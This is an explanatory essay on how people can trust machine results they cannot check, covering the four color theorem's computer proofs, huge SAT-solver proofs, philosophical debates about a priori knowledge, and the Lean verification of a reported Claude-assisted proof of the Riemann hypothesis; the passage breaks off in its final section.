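# Judging machine results that people cannot check: superiority in one domain and in all domains

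## What does it mean for a machine to outpace people in one domain, or in all of them?

Since at least 1976, computers have produced results that no person can check. That year Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to finish their proof of the four color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. They had reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, and their program spent more than a month working through them. Duede and Davey (2024) explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the proof is too long for any mathematician to go through step by step.

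That program did one job, but Claude, a language model from Anthropic, does many. A language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce its own. People use Claude to write software, draft contracts and get advice, and in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof takes up 17 million lines of computer code, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

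Both machines give answers that people can't personally verify, but one beat people at a single task, while the other beats them at a large and growing number. Does that difference matter when deciding whether to believe an answer? And is more computing power enough to take a machine from the first condition to the second?

### Narrow, general and superhuman

A narrow system handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or checking map colorings, while a general system handles many unrelated kinds. Neither term describes how well a system performs, so a third term, scope, is useful for the range of tasks on which a machine does better than people. A language model that writes mediocre poems, code and legal advice is general but has almost no scope, while a chess engine is narrow and has a scope of one.

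In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) used a grid to classify progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that is as capable as a person at most tasks. One axis is breadth, either narrow or general, and the other is performance. Above "No AI", the performance levels are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). They classified Stockfish, a chess engine, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman narrow systems. In 2023 the superhuman general category was empty, and the general systems of that year, including ChatGPT, rated no higher than Emerging.

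Breadth requires combining skills as well as having many of them. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares the ordinary specialist with the polymath, who is expert in many fields and can therefore tackle problems that don't fit neatly into any of them. He later added that expertise in several areas counts only if the person has worked to integrate them. By that standard, fifty separate narrow programs don't make a general system, but a single model that can apply chemistry to a legal dispute does qualify as one.

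A superhuman machine does better than the best people at a stated task, under a stated measure, so whether a machine qualifies depends heavily on how the task and measure are defined. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI invited about forty strong mathematics students and specialists to a competition at MIT, split them into eight teams and gave them four and a half hours for 23 hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on that kind of problem, solved 22% of them. That beat the average team, which solved 19%, but fell short of the 35% solved by at least one team, and some team had solved every problem the model did. Neither human score is obviously the fair comparison, because pooling the teams gave people eight tries at each problem to the model's one, while no single team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields. Newer models do far better than o4-mini, but "superhuman"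 is still ambiguous.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a much higher standard for superintelligence, which they describe as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix a date because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a cutoff, people could in principle match any machine by first building one like it and then giving it the problem.

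A machine can be superhuman on average and still get something wrong that a competent person would get right. A chess rating sums up many games, but someone about to rely on a single answer also cares about the machine's worst results. Go programs that outplay every professional have lost to amateurs using strange strategies that would not fool a decent human player. Language models can also vary from one attempt to the next. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that the same system can produce wildly different results on the same task, particularly when the task has many steps.

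### How much is "all"?

Nobody has a list of all domains, so "better than people at everything" can't be meant literally. Morris and colleagues required a general system to reach a given level of performance on most cognitive tasks, but not physical ones, and did not specify how many tasks count as "most". They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people count as generally intelligent even though each person is better at some tasks than others. Testers can show that a system is not general at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't, but a finding that it is general is always provisional, because testers keep adding tasks.

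Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the grid's two-way split between narrow and general and, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), replaced it with five levels of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such classifications.

Breadth can also be made a matter of degree by scoring it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a machine that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They take ten components of human cognition from psychology, including reasoning, general knowledge and visual processing, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57%. It had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep acquiring and retaining new information.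 A machine with no zeros and no full marks could also score 57%, so the total doesn't show how evenly a machine's abilities are spread.

Burnell and colleagues avoid that problem by keeping the parts separate. They also use ten faculties, though not the same ten, and for each they calculate what percentage of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the system outperforms. The result is a profile. They expect a system that is above the median on nine faculties and below it on the tenth to struggle with at least some real work. They think even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample captures the whole range of what people can do.

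To judge a particular result, it is much more useful to know which fields a machine outdoes people in than how many. Suppose that a machine outdoes people in 95 fields out of 100. Its answers in the other five will be just as fluent, so a reader who knows only the total can't tell when an answer comes from one of them.

Much of machines' progress on these scales has come with more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. More compute at run time lets a finished system search further or reason longer about a question, as when a chess engine plays better with an hour than with a second. Scaling means improving a system by giving it more compute, data or size while leaving the method largely unchanged. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the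 compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years.

Strictly speaking, only the first two of those factors are scaling. The factor of three comes from better methods, and a writer who credits scaling with some new ability is often crediting better methods too. The multiplication also does not show whether the extra compute widens a machine's scope or mostly improves it at what it already does well.

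### Finding, checking and understanding

The number 2,027,651,281 is the product of two smaller whole numbers, 44,021 and 46,061. Someone looking for them with a pencil, trying the primes in order, will reject more than four thousand before reaching 44,021. Someone who is given the pair can check it by multiplication in only a few minutes, and the check works equally well whether the pair came from a mathematician, a computer or a guess.

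The person who multiplies the pair still doesn't know how the friend found it. Understanding an answer means knowing why it holds, well enough to explain it or use the idea elsewhere, and this often lags far behind checking it. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, writes that everyone is satisfied that the four color theorem is true, but nobody has a proof that lets a reader see why four colors always suffice. This may be changing, since Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes work that gave mathematicians new insights into the underlying structures. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had a similar complaint about the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem that Alpöge settled with Claude. One can confirm that the answer is correct, he told Fortune (2026), "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."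 Alpöge said of the Riemann proof, in remarks quoted by Mint, that he was presenting it before he had mastered the mathematics around it. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) treats a proliferation of esoteric AI proofs, many of them correct, as the likely future.

Programs can check results too. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic, and the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are in Lean, a language for writing proofs that such a program can test. So a program may be able to check a result that no person can. The check needs to be independent, meaning that its reliability does not depend on the machine that produced the answer. Multiplying the two factors is an independent check, but asking a language model whether it is sure is not.

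### Two views of an unchecked result

The continuity view holds that general systems add nothing new in kind. For half a century, people have trusted computer results that they can't check, and the new machines just produce more of them. Cook takes this view of a recent proof from a team at OpenAI, which showed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. He grants that the computers did higher-level tasks for that team than the mainframe did for Appel and Haken, and with less direct programming, but he writes that "machines do what they are told to do."

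History partly supports the continuity view. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes how large computer proofs were controversial until mathematicians developed habits that made them respectable. They published code that others could rerun, and they confined the computation to clearly stated lemmas, separate from the conceptual argument. The paper predicts a similar adjustment to AI-generated mathematics. Duede and Davey mention Detlefsen and Luker, who argued in 1980 that mathematics had always been in some sense empirical, so even Appel and Haken's computer proof was not philosophically new.

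On the breadth view, a machine's scope changes the basis for trusting it. People who trust the map program can describe how it takes the cases one by one and looks for a coloring of each. No comparable description covers a system that handles nearly everything, so trust in it has to rest on something else, most likely its results on other questions. Hanson's polymath shows the problem with this. The polymath uses tools from outside the specialist's field, and the specialist, who doesn't know them, can't tell whether they apply and tends to assume they don't. A long, clear track record on questions whose answers people could check might change the specialist's mind, but often there isn't one. When the polymath is a machine that knows more fields than any person, every human judge is in the specialist's position.

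The map program is easy to trust partly because it is transparent, meaning that people understand the rules it uses to reach its output. Language models are opaque, because nobody can state the rules that turn a question into an answer. But a machine can be opaque without being broad. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network, a program that learns its own rules from examples, whose only task is to judge whether four colors are enough to color a map. It has never made a mistake in testing, and no one can say how it works. That network is as narrow as the program of 1976 and as opaque as Claude. A defender of the breadth view therefore needs an argument that would still hold if every machine involved were equally opaque.

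The continuity view also has a weakness, because its supporters' favorite cases come from mathematics, where checks are unusually good. Sorting results by the kind of machine and the kind of check makes this easier to see.

| | An independent check exists | No independent check exists |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | The four color program, whose theorem a proof checker confirmed in 2005 | A chess engine's move in a position too deep for any grandmaster |
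| General system | Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's checker passed | Claude's advice on whether a company should merge with a rival |

For results in the column with checks, it seems not to matter whether a machine outpaces people in one domain or in all of them. Lean's checker is a conventional program that applies fixed rules, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* stresses how different it is from a statistical model like Claude. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that people need to trust only the checker, not the model's reasoning. A result can also change columns. In 1976 no proof checker could handle the four color theorem, so for almost thirty years the program used to prove it belonged nearer the right-hand side of the table than it does now.

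People cannot check either the chess move or the merger advice, but the two cases differ. No grandmaster can confirm that the engine's move is the best one, but chess games usually end within hours, and the engine has won a great many of them, so its record is at exactly the task in question. A merger happens once. Its results arrive years later, mixed up with everything else that happened to the company, and nobody sees how things would have gone without it. The breadth view has its best case here, because Claude's many successes are at other tasks, such as proofs and software, and whether they are evidence about its merger advice is the point in dispute.

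Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the methods behind the proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, general systems will pull ahead of people fastest on questions whose answers can be checked, where the systems' breadth matters least to the person judging them. People will then be tempted to extend the same confidence to questions whose answers can't be checked, such as those about a merger.

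## Why is the four color theorem accepted when no person can check its proof?

The four color theorem covers infinitely many maps, so no computer could have proved it by coloring them one at a time. The program that Appel and Haken ran in 1976 only had to finish an argument that mathematicians had been building for almost a century, and most of that argument is easy enough to follow by hand.

The argument begins by supposing that the theorem is false. Some maps then need five colors, and one of these, the "smallest bad map", has the fewest regions. Four colors are enough for any map with fewer regions. If the smallest bad map can't exist, there are no bad maps and the theorem is true.

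### Kempe's proof

Arthur Cayley, an English mathematician, showed that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three regions meet at every meeting point. Suppose such a map has F regions, V meeting points and E borders. Three borders meet at each meeting point and each border has two ends, so 3V = 2E. Euler's formula for maps on a plane or a sphere gives F + V = E + 2. Together these equations give 6F − 2E = 12.

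Each region gets a score of 6 − k, where k is the number of its neighbors. Every border belongs to two regions, so the k's add up to 2E and the scores add up to 6F − 2E, which is 12. A region with six or more neighbors scores zero or less, so at least one region must have five or fewer.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied under Cayley, applied this fact to the smallest map that four colors can't color, if one exists. He left a region with at most five neighbors blank. The rest is a smaller map, so four colors are enough for it. If the blank region has two or three neighbors, they use at most three colors, and the fourth is free. If it has four neighbors, they might use all four colors, say red, green, blue and yellow in clockwise order. Kempe then traced every red or blue region connected to the red neighbor through other red or blue regions. If this chain doesn't reach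 the blue neighbor, swapping red and blue along it turns the red neighbor blue and frees red for the blank region. If the chain does reach the blue neighbor, it separates the green neighbor from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow on the green neighbor's side frees green.

When a region had five neighbors, Kempe needed two swaps to free a color for it. Each swap works by itself, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that one swap can disturb the chain the other relies on, leaving two neighboring regions with the same color. Heawood used the part of the argument that still worked to prove that five colors are always enough, but the four color problem was open again.

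Philosophers call a proof surveyable if it is short and clear enough for a person to follow from beginning to end. Kempe's proof was surveyable, but eleven years passed before anyone noticed that it was wrong. Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof in 1880, and Julius Petersen found the mistake in it eleven years later. These two cases count against the view that the theorem was on safer ground when people could read its proofs.

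### A longer list

Appel and Haken repaired Kempe's last case by replacing it with many larger ones. A configuration is a small group of neighboring regions. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if every four-coloring of the rest of the map extends to the whole map, after swaps like Kempe's if necessary. If some maps needed more than four colors, the smallest of them couldn't contain a reducible configuration, because the rest of it would be a smaller map, whose four-coloring would extend to the whole. So an unavoidable set of only reducible configurations proves the theorem.

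Kempe's set had four members, regions with two, three, four and five neighbors. The set is unavoidable, but he had a valid argument for only the first three members. In 1904 Paul Wernicke, a doctoral student in Göttingen, replaced the five-neighbor region with two larger configurations, a pair of touching five-neighbor regions and a five-neighbor region touching a six-neighbor one.

His result is a good small example of how mathematicians show that a set is unavoidable. Suppose a map in which every region has at least five neighbors contains neither of Wernicke's configurations. Then each five-neighbor region touches only regions with seven or more neighbors. The scores from before total 12, and moving them between regions doesn't change that total. Each five-neighbor region starts with a score of 1, gives a fifth of a point to each of its neighbors, and ends at zero. Six-neighbor regions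 start at zero and receive nothing. A seven-neighbor region starts at −1 and would have to touch at least six five-neighbor regions to end above zero, but six can't fit around it without two of them touching. An eight-neighbor region starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, and regions with more neighbors end even lower. No region ends with a positive score, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible. So the map must contain one of the two configurations.

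Mathematicians call this method discharging, because the scores behave like electric charge. Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who worked on the problem from about 1935, invented it and first published it in 1969. Neither of Wernicke's configurations is reducible, so a longer list was needed, and Heesch came to believe it would have about ten thousand entries. In 1948 Haken, then a student at Kiel, heard Heesch lecture on the subject. According to the mathematician Robin Wilson, who wrote a book on the problem, Haken understood little of the lecture but remembered that Heesch was cheerful about the remaining nine and a half thousand cases, which Heesch was working through at about one a day.

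### What the computer tested

The American mathematician G. D. Birkhoff showed in 1913 how to test a configuration larger than a single region. His example was a diamond of four regions with five neighbors each, surrounded by a ring of six regions. Of the 31 essentially different ways to color the ring, 16 extend directly to the diamond. Kempe's swaps turn each of the other 15 into one that does, so the diamond is reducible.

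The program did the same for bigger rings. It listed the colorings of the ring, marked those that extend to the configuration, and checked whether swaps could turn the unmarked ones into marked ones. If it could mark every coloring in this way, the configuration was reducible. Some configurations needed a stronger test, in which a modified map with fewer regions left fewer ring colorings to consider. Appel and Haken point out in a 1977 Scientific American article that a "yes" from such a program is conclusive, while a "no" means only that this method failed.

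For each configuration, the computer had to check that every coloring of the surrounding ring worked out. The number of colorings roughly triples with each region added to the ring. A ring of six has 31, a ring of eleven has 7,381 and a ring of fourteen has 199,291. Appel and Haken estimated that someone working a 40-hour week would need about five years to check the computer's output for just one of the harder configurations. Descriptions of the proof often simplify this. Duede and Davey, for instance, write that the computer checked whether four colors are enough for each map on the list. That would have been easy, because a configuration of eight regions with a ring of fourteen makes a map of only 22 regions, and by 1950 mathematicians had proved that four colors are enough for any map with fewer than 36.

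By 1965 Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher with a mathematics degree, had written Heesch's first program for this, for the computer at the University of Hanover, and confirmed that Birkhoff's diamond was reducible. Heesch and Dürre estimated that all ten thousand cases might take fifty thousand hours. Later they moved to a much faster machine at the Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island, where Yoshio Shimamoto, the director of the computer center, was working on the problem himself. In September 1971 Shimamoto found that the entire theorem would follow if one horseshoe-shaped configuration with a ring of fourteen passed the basic test. Heesch recognized it as one he had already listed as passing, but Shimamoto asked for a second check. Rumors of a proof had spread around the world by the time the configuration failed that check, which took 26 hours.

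### Building the list

Most people in the field collected reducible configurations and hoped to assemble them into an unavoidable set. Haken instead decided to look for an unavoidable set first and test its configurations for reducibility later. He wanted a set without certain features that Heesch had noticed no reducible configuration seemed to have. After Haken said in a lecture that he was giving up until computers improved, Appel, a colleague at the University of Illinois and an experienced programmer, offered to help.

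Appel and Haken started in 1972. In *The existence of unavoidable sets of geographically good configurations* (1976), they proved that a finite unavoidable set exists whose members avoid two of the three suspicious features. Meanwhile they ran a program that carried out the discharging, and changed it every couple of weeks in response to its results. By 1975 it was producing strategies that they had not expected and thought cleverer than their own, and they compared it to a chess-playing machine.

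This doesn't fit well with Cook's view that the mainframe did not generate the proof and simply executed the program it was given. But the program that surprised Appel and Haken is not part of the proof. When they needed to change its structure late in 1975, they decided that rewriting it would be too much trouble, threw it out and did the final discharging by hand. Only the reducibility program remained, and its method was entirely routine. The discarded program helped them find the proof, but nobody has to trust it to believe the theorem.

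The final discharging procedure had 487 rules. Appel and Haken, with help from Haken's daughter Dorothea, went through about 10,000 neighborhoods by hand, and the computer tested about 2,000 configurations. If a configuration's test hadn't succeeded within 90 minutes on one machine, or 30 minutes on a faster one, they dropped the configuration and found a substitute, which was usually easy. The whole effort used 1,200 hours on three computers. In late June 1976 Appel wrote on the department's blackboard that "modulo careful checking" four colors seemed to suffice.

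Published accounts disagree about the length of the final list. The preprint that went out that July had 1,936 configurations, and Yu and Jia (2025) still give that number in *Truth Without Comprehension*. Wilson explains that Appel and Haken then found that some configurations appeared twice and that others were unnecessary because they contained smaller ones already on the list. The version they published in December 1977 had 1,482, and they later reduced it to 1,405. Duede and Davey and Cook use 1,834, which is most likely the length partway through this pruning, since it lies between the first two totals. The theorem holds whichever list one uses, because extra configurations don't stop a set from being unavoidable.

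### Which half people should have worried about

At a meeting in Toronto in August 1976, Haken explained the proof to a packed hall and got polite applause. Many of the mathematicians there were uneasy about a proof that depended on more than a thousand hours of computing, and they suspected that the printouts contained an error. One department head refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He said that first-rate mathematicians would no longer look for a decent proof because they could not be the first to prove the theorem.

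Some critics cared less about correctness than about understanding. To Ian Stewart, a mathematician and popular writer, the existence of an unavoidable set of reducible configurations looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", a complaint that more checking can't answer.

Checking could reduce the fear of errors, and it started at once. Laurel Appel, Kenneth's daughter, read 700 pages of the work done by hand in a month and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typos. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the remaining fifty took five days. The journal chose Frank Allaire, a Canadian, as one referee. He had been a few months from finishing his own proof, and his methods for testing reducibility were better than Appel and Haken's. The referees repeated the reducibility tests with an independent program. Jean Mayer, in France, went through the discharging with Appel step by step.

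In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a German student, checked about 40% of the discharging for his thesis and found a real error, which took Haken two weeks to fix. Rumors that the proof had collapsed went around for years. The error he found was in the part that people had done by hand. Nobody has found a significant error in the reducibility results.

Robertson, Sanders and colleagues drew the same distinction in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997). They gave two reasons why some doubt remained about the 1976 proof. Part of it used a computer, which they thought might be "a necessary evil". They were more disturbed that the part for people to check was so complicated that, as far as they knew, no one had independently checked all of it. In 1993 they tried to read the proof and quickly gave up. Checking the computer part alone would have meant typing in about 1,400 configurations by hand. They decided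 it would be easier, and more fun, to find their own proof by the same general method.

Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas took a year to produce their own proof, which uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They gave the computer more to do than Appel and Haken had. The longest part of their discharging argument runs to about 13,000 lines. A person could check any single line but could not realistically check them all, so the four mathematicians wrote the argument in a form that a program could read. On a workstation of the time, the reducibility tests took about three hours and the discharging about twenty minutes. They put the programs and data online for anyone to run.

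They even worried about whether the configurations in the computer file matched the ones drawn in their appendix, since one step of the proof relied on a reader looking at the drawings. So they had the program check that step as well.

Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the paper's referees, then repeated the computer work with his own programs, written in a different programming language. He ran them on two computers with different processors, a 486 and a Pentium, and found no discrepancies. Using two processors was a sensible precaution because users had learned in 1994 that some Pentium chips made mistakes in division. Yu and Jia cite this flaw as a reason not to assume that hardware works correctly.

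In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished a formal proof that a proof checker could go through from start to finish. Toft and Jensen note in *Problem 2.1* that a computer still does the checking, but with general software for mathematical proofs, not software written for this problem. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) gave another proof, which uses only the basic reducibility test but needs a longer list of 2,822 configurations.

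### Two hundred terabytes

If the trouble with the four color proof was its length, later proofs are far worse. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². If 3 and 4 are in one group, 5 has to go in the other. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for the solution. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that no such division is possible, because the numbers can be divided this way only up to 7,824.

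There are 2 to the power 7,825 ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two groups, a figure with 2,356 digits, so trying them all was impossible. Heule and colleagues wrote the problem as a logical formula. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second, and each triple adds the condition that its three variables are not all the same. They split the problem into a million cases, using rules of thumb to decide where to split, and gave the cases to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying every condition. The job took about two days on 800 processor cores, and no case had a solution.

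A solver's answer of "no solution" would be hard to trust on its own, because fast solvers are intricate programs. So the solver also recorded its reasoning, and this record, almost 200 terabytes long, is the proof. Each line adds a condition to the formula, and a separate program confirms that the addition could not make a solvable formula unsolvable. The record ends in a contradiction, so the original formula had no solution. The checking program doesn't need any of the solver's techniques. Heule and colleagues checked the proof this way and published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes from which anyone can rebuild it.

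*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an even stricter independent check, which used a checking program with its own formal proof of correctness. The researchers solved the million cases again, which took 508 days of processor time spread over many machines, and spent another 871 days converting the records into a more detailed format that filled 389 terabytes. The verified program took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases left nothing out and 2,608 days of computing to confirm that none of them had a solution. This establishes the theorem provided that the formula correctly expresses the problem. People have to check that condition themselves, and they can, since the rule for building the formula fits in a sentence or two.

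Yu and Jia are not reassured by proofs of this size. They cite a two-petabyte proof on a related problem about dividing numbers into groups, and point out that spot checks can't help much, because even billions of samples would cover a negligible fraction of it. They are right about sampling, since one bad case among the million would ruin the result. But the independent check here went through every case, as Fijavž had with the 633 configurations.

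### Reasoning or experiment?

Philosophers still disagree about what kind of knowledge people have of the four color theorem. Mathematical knowledge is traditionally considered a priori, meaning that it rests on reasoning alone and not on observation. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four color theorem broke with this tradition. As Duede and Davey reconstruct his argument, someone who believes the theorem because of the computer's output needs the extra premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. This premise is about a piece of equipment, like the claim that a thermometer is accurate, and pure reasoning can't establish it. On this argument, people do know the theorem, but in the way they know the results of an experiment.

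If mathematics had always been partly empirical, as Detlefsen and Luker held, then Kempe's readers were also relying on an observed fact, that careful mathematicians usually notice mistakes. Kempe's mistake, which took eleven years to find, is a good example of how that reliance can fail.

Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's premise in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may remember that she has already proved a certain lemma and carry on. She hasn't done an experiment on her brain, and she didn't need to test her memory first. She relies on the reasoning she remembers. If her memory were part of the evidence for the theorem, mathematical papers would have to include claims about how good their authors' memories were. Burge calls memory a resource for reasoning, and thinks people are entitled to believe such resources unless they have grounds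 for doubt, such as learning that they have been misremembering things all day. He thinks Appel and Haken's program is also a resource for reasoning, whereas using a thermometer goes beyond reasoning.

Duede and Davey argue that Appel and Haken's program could give its users a priori knowledge because it was transparent. The program did what Appel and Haken would have done by hand, only faster and without getting tired. At any moment they could in principle have said which configuration it was working on and how far it had got. Duede and Davey borrow two conditions for transparency from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. People must know the rules that the program follows, and they must be able to see how the code carries those rules out. Appel and Haken's program met both conditions, so its method was clear even though the proof was too long to survey. This argument covers only the program's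 work on the configurations, since people produced the argument that the list of configurations is unavoidable.

One objection is that Appel and Haken had to test their program before using it, which looks like gathering evidence for Tymoczko's premise. Duede and Davey answer that the tests showed only that the machine could do this kind of reasoning, and that once people are satisfied of that, their ground for believing the theorem is the reasoning itself. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the entitlement depend on the absence of doubt, and in this case there was a good deal of doubt. Mathematicians responded by running other programs on other machines, as a laboratory would to confirm a surprising measurement. Tymoczko's account describes that behavior better than Burge's does, but Burge's account, like Duede and Davey's, better explains why a second program was possible at all.

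Who is right about the label makes little difference to whether we should believe the theorem. Tymoczko never denied that people know the theorem is true. The philosophical argument matters more when nobody understands the program.

### A network that gives the same answer

Duede and Davey imagine giving all 1,834 configurations to their neural network, which never made a mistake in testing. Within minutes it reports that four colors are enough for all of them. They think this gives strong inductive support for the theorem, based on past cases, but not the kind of knowledge that Appel and Haken had, because nobody can say what method the network used. Burge had already imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations no one can follow. If the genius has usually been right, it is sensible to believe the next claim, but the claim isn't a proof.

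The example works better if the network judges whether each configuration is reducible, as the real program did, because a person can check whether four colors are enough for a small map by coloring it. Reducibility has no such simple check, and the theorem needs every judgment to be right. If the network is wrong about one configuration in a thousand and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it is right about all 1,482 configurations in the published proof is about 23%. Appel and Haken could tolerate an occasional bad configuration because their method made it easy to swap in another, but someone relying on the network wouldn't know which one to replace.

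High scores are also easy to get on this task. While looking for their list, Robertson and colleagues examined 15,165 configurations that met some simple conditions suggested by Heesch, and reduced 14,051 of them. A network that always answered "reducible" would have scored 93% on that collection.

Heesch's judgment was something like the network's. Haken was fascinated that he could look at a configuration and say at once whether it was reducible. Wilson reports that Heesch was right at least 80% of the time, though nobody knew quite how he did it. His judgment was very useful for deciding what to test, and the features he had noticed guided Haken's whole search. But the horseshoe showed why his verdicts could not go into the proof, and no one proposed to put them there.

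People trusted the program more than they could trust Heesch or the network because anyone could learn its method from a journal and its task was fixed. It answered one kind of question about one kind of object, and no one had to judge what would count as a right answer. Programmers could first test it on cases that people had worked out by hand, such as Birkhoff's diamond. Because the method was known and the task was fixed, Allaire and Fijavž could repeat the work without using any of the original code. If their programs had shared a mistake with the originals, several people would have had to make it separately.

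Nobody could repeat the network's work in that way. Running it again would show only that it gives the same answer twice. Someone could train another network on similar examples, but if the two agreed, the reason might be that both had learned to recognize reducible configurations, or that both had learned the same error from the examples.

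## If a proof checker passes the proof, does it matter what kind of machine found it?

The imaginary network that judges configurations gives only a verdict, so anyone who doubts it has nothing to examine. If a machine also writes out a proof, another program can check it line by line, and then it shouldn't matter how often the machine is wrong. The same would apply if a machine produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no one has yet proved.

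Bernhard Riemann studied a function now called the zeta function. Its zeros, the inputs at which its value is zero, govern the spacing of the prime numbers. Riemann conjectured that every zero except the negative even integers is a complex number with real part 1/2.

Alpöge released his proof on November 20, 2026, as a four-page note and a library of Lean code. The library has 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Claude had also written an explanation in ordinary language that ran to more than a quarter of a million pages. Alpöge withheld it, calling it a "massive unreadable travesty", Hindustan Times reported, so mathematicians had only the code. Reading the code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days, and checking a line takes much longer than reading it.

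Mathematicians had met proofs too big to referee before. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. After four years of work, twelve referees said they were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales began turning the proof into one that a computer could check in January 2003 and finished in August 2014, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura made public in 2015, is another tool for checking proofs by computer.

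### How a kernel checks a proof

People and language models write Lean proofs with many shortcuts, which a large program called the elaborator expands into a long, completely explicit form. A small program called the kernel then checks that form. A mistake in the elaborator does little harm, because the kernel doesn't rely on it and rejects an expanded proof that isn't valid.

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with the statement on the first line and the proof on the second:

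```
theorem detach (p q : Prop) (h : p → q) (a : p) : q :=
  h a
```

The theorem is that, for any two statements p and q, q follows from a proof h that p implies q and a proof a of p. Lean treats a proof that p implies q as a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, so the second line applies h to a.

The kernel looks up h and finds that it needs a proof of p. It looks up a and finds that it is one. So "h a" is a proof of q, which matches the claim on the first line, and the kernel accepts the theorem. If the second line were "a h", the kernel would reject it, because a is not a function. It makes no difference what p and q are about or who wrote the second line. The kernel has other rules, for unfolding definitions and for calculation, but a proof of 17 million lines is still a long series of small steps like this one.

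### What the Lean community checked

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, posted four questions that people should ask about any proof "checked in Lean". *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities published the day after the release, answers all four for Alpöge's proof. Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems that most mathematics in Lean depends on.

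Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement is the right one. Alpöge didn't have to write it, because Mathlib already contained a one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had examined.

The code also has to compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled it on their own machines and got the same file. Andrew Sutherland's isolated rebuild at MIT was identical to the last byte, according to Xataka.

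People must also check that the code proves the right statement, because a file can be named after a famous theorem but prove something else. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the hypothesis and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's library proves, and the two matched.

Finally, the proof has to be valid and not exploit a flaw in Lean. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. One, nanoda, took 28 minutes. A Lean file can run code while it compiles, so a malicious file might interfere with its own check. The checkers worked on an export, a record of the proof that contains no runnable code and so can't interfere.

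*Гипотеза Римана (2026)* describes a public log in which Sutherland recorded the checks that continued after the announcement. On November 22 a repeat check of the whole export with the official kernel was still running, while another checker, lean4lean, had accepted all 175,187 files. The checks that had finished found no errors. They covered Riemann's own conjecture and the library's proof of the same claim about the zeros of a wider family, the Dirichlet functions, but not every function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis.

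### What people still have to trust

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug at once. That is nearly right, but it leaves out that all the checkers test the same formal statement, allow the same axioms and use the same logic.

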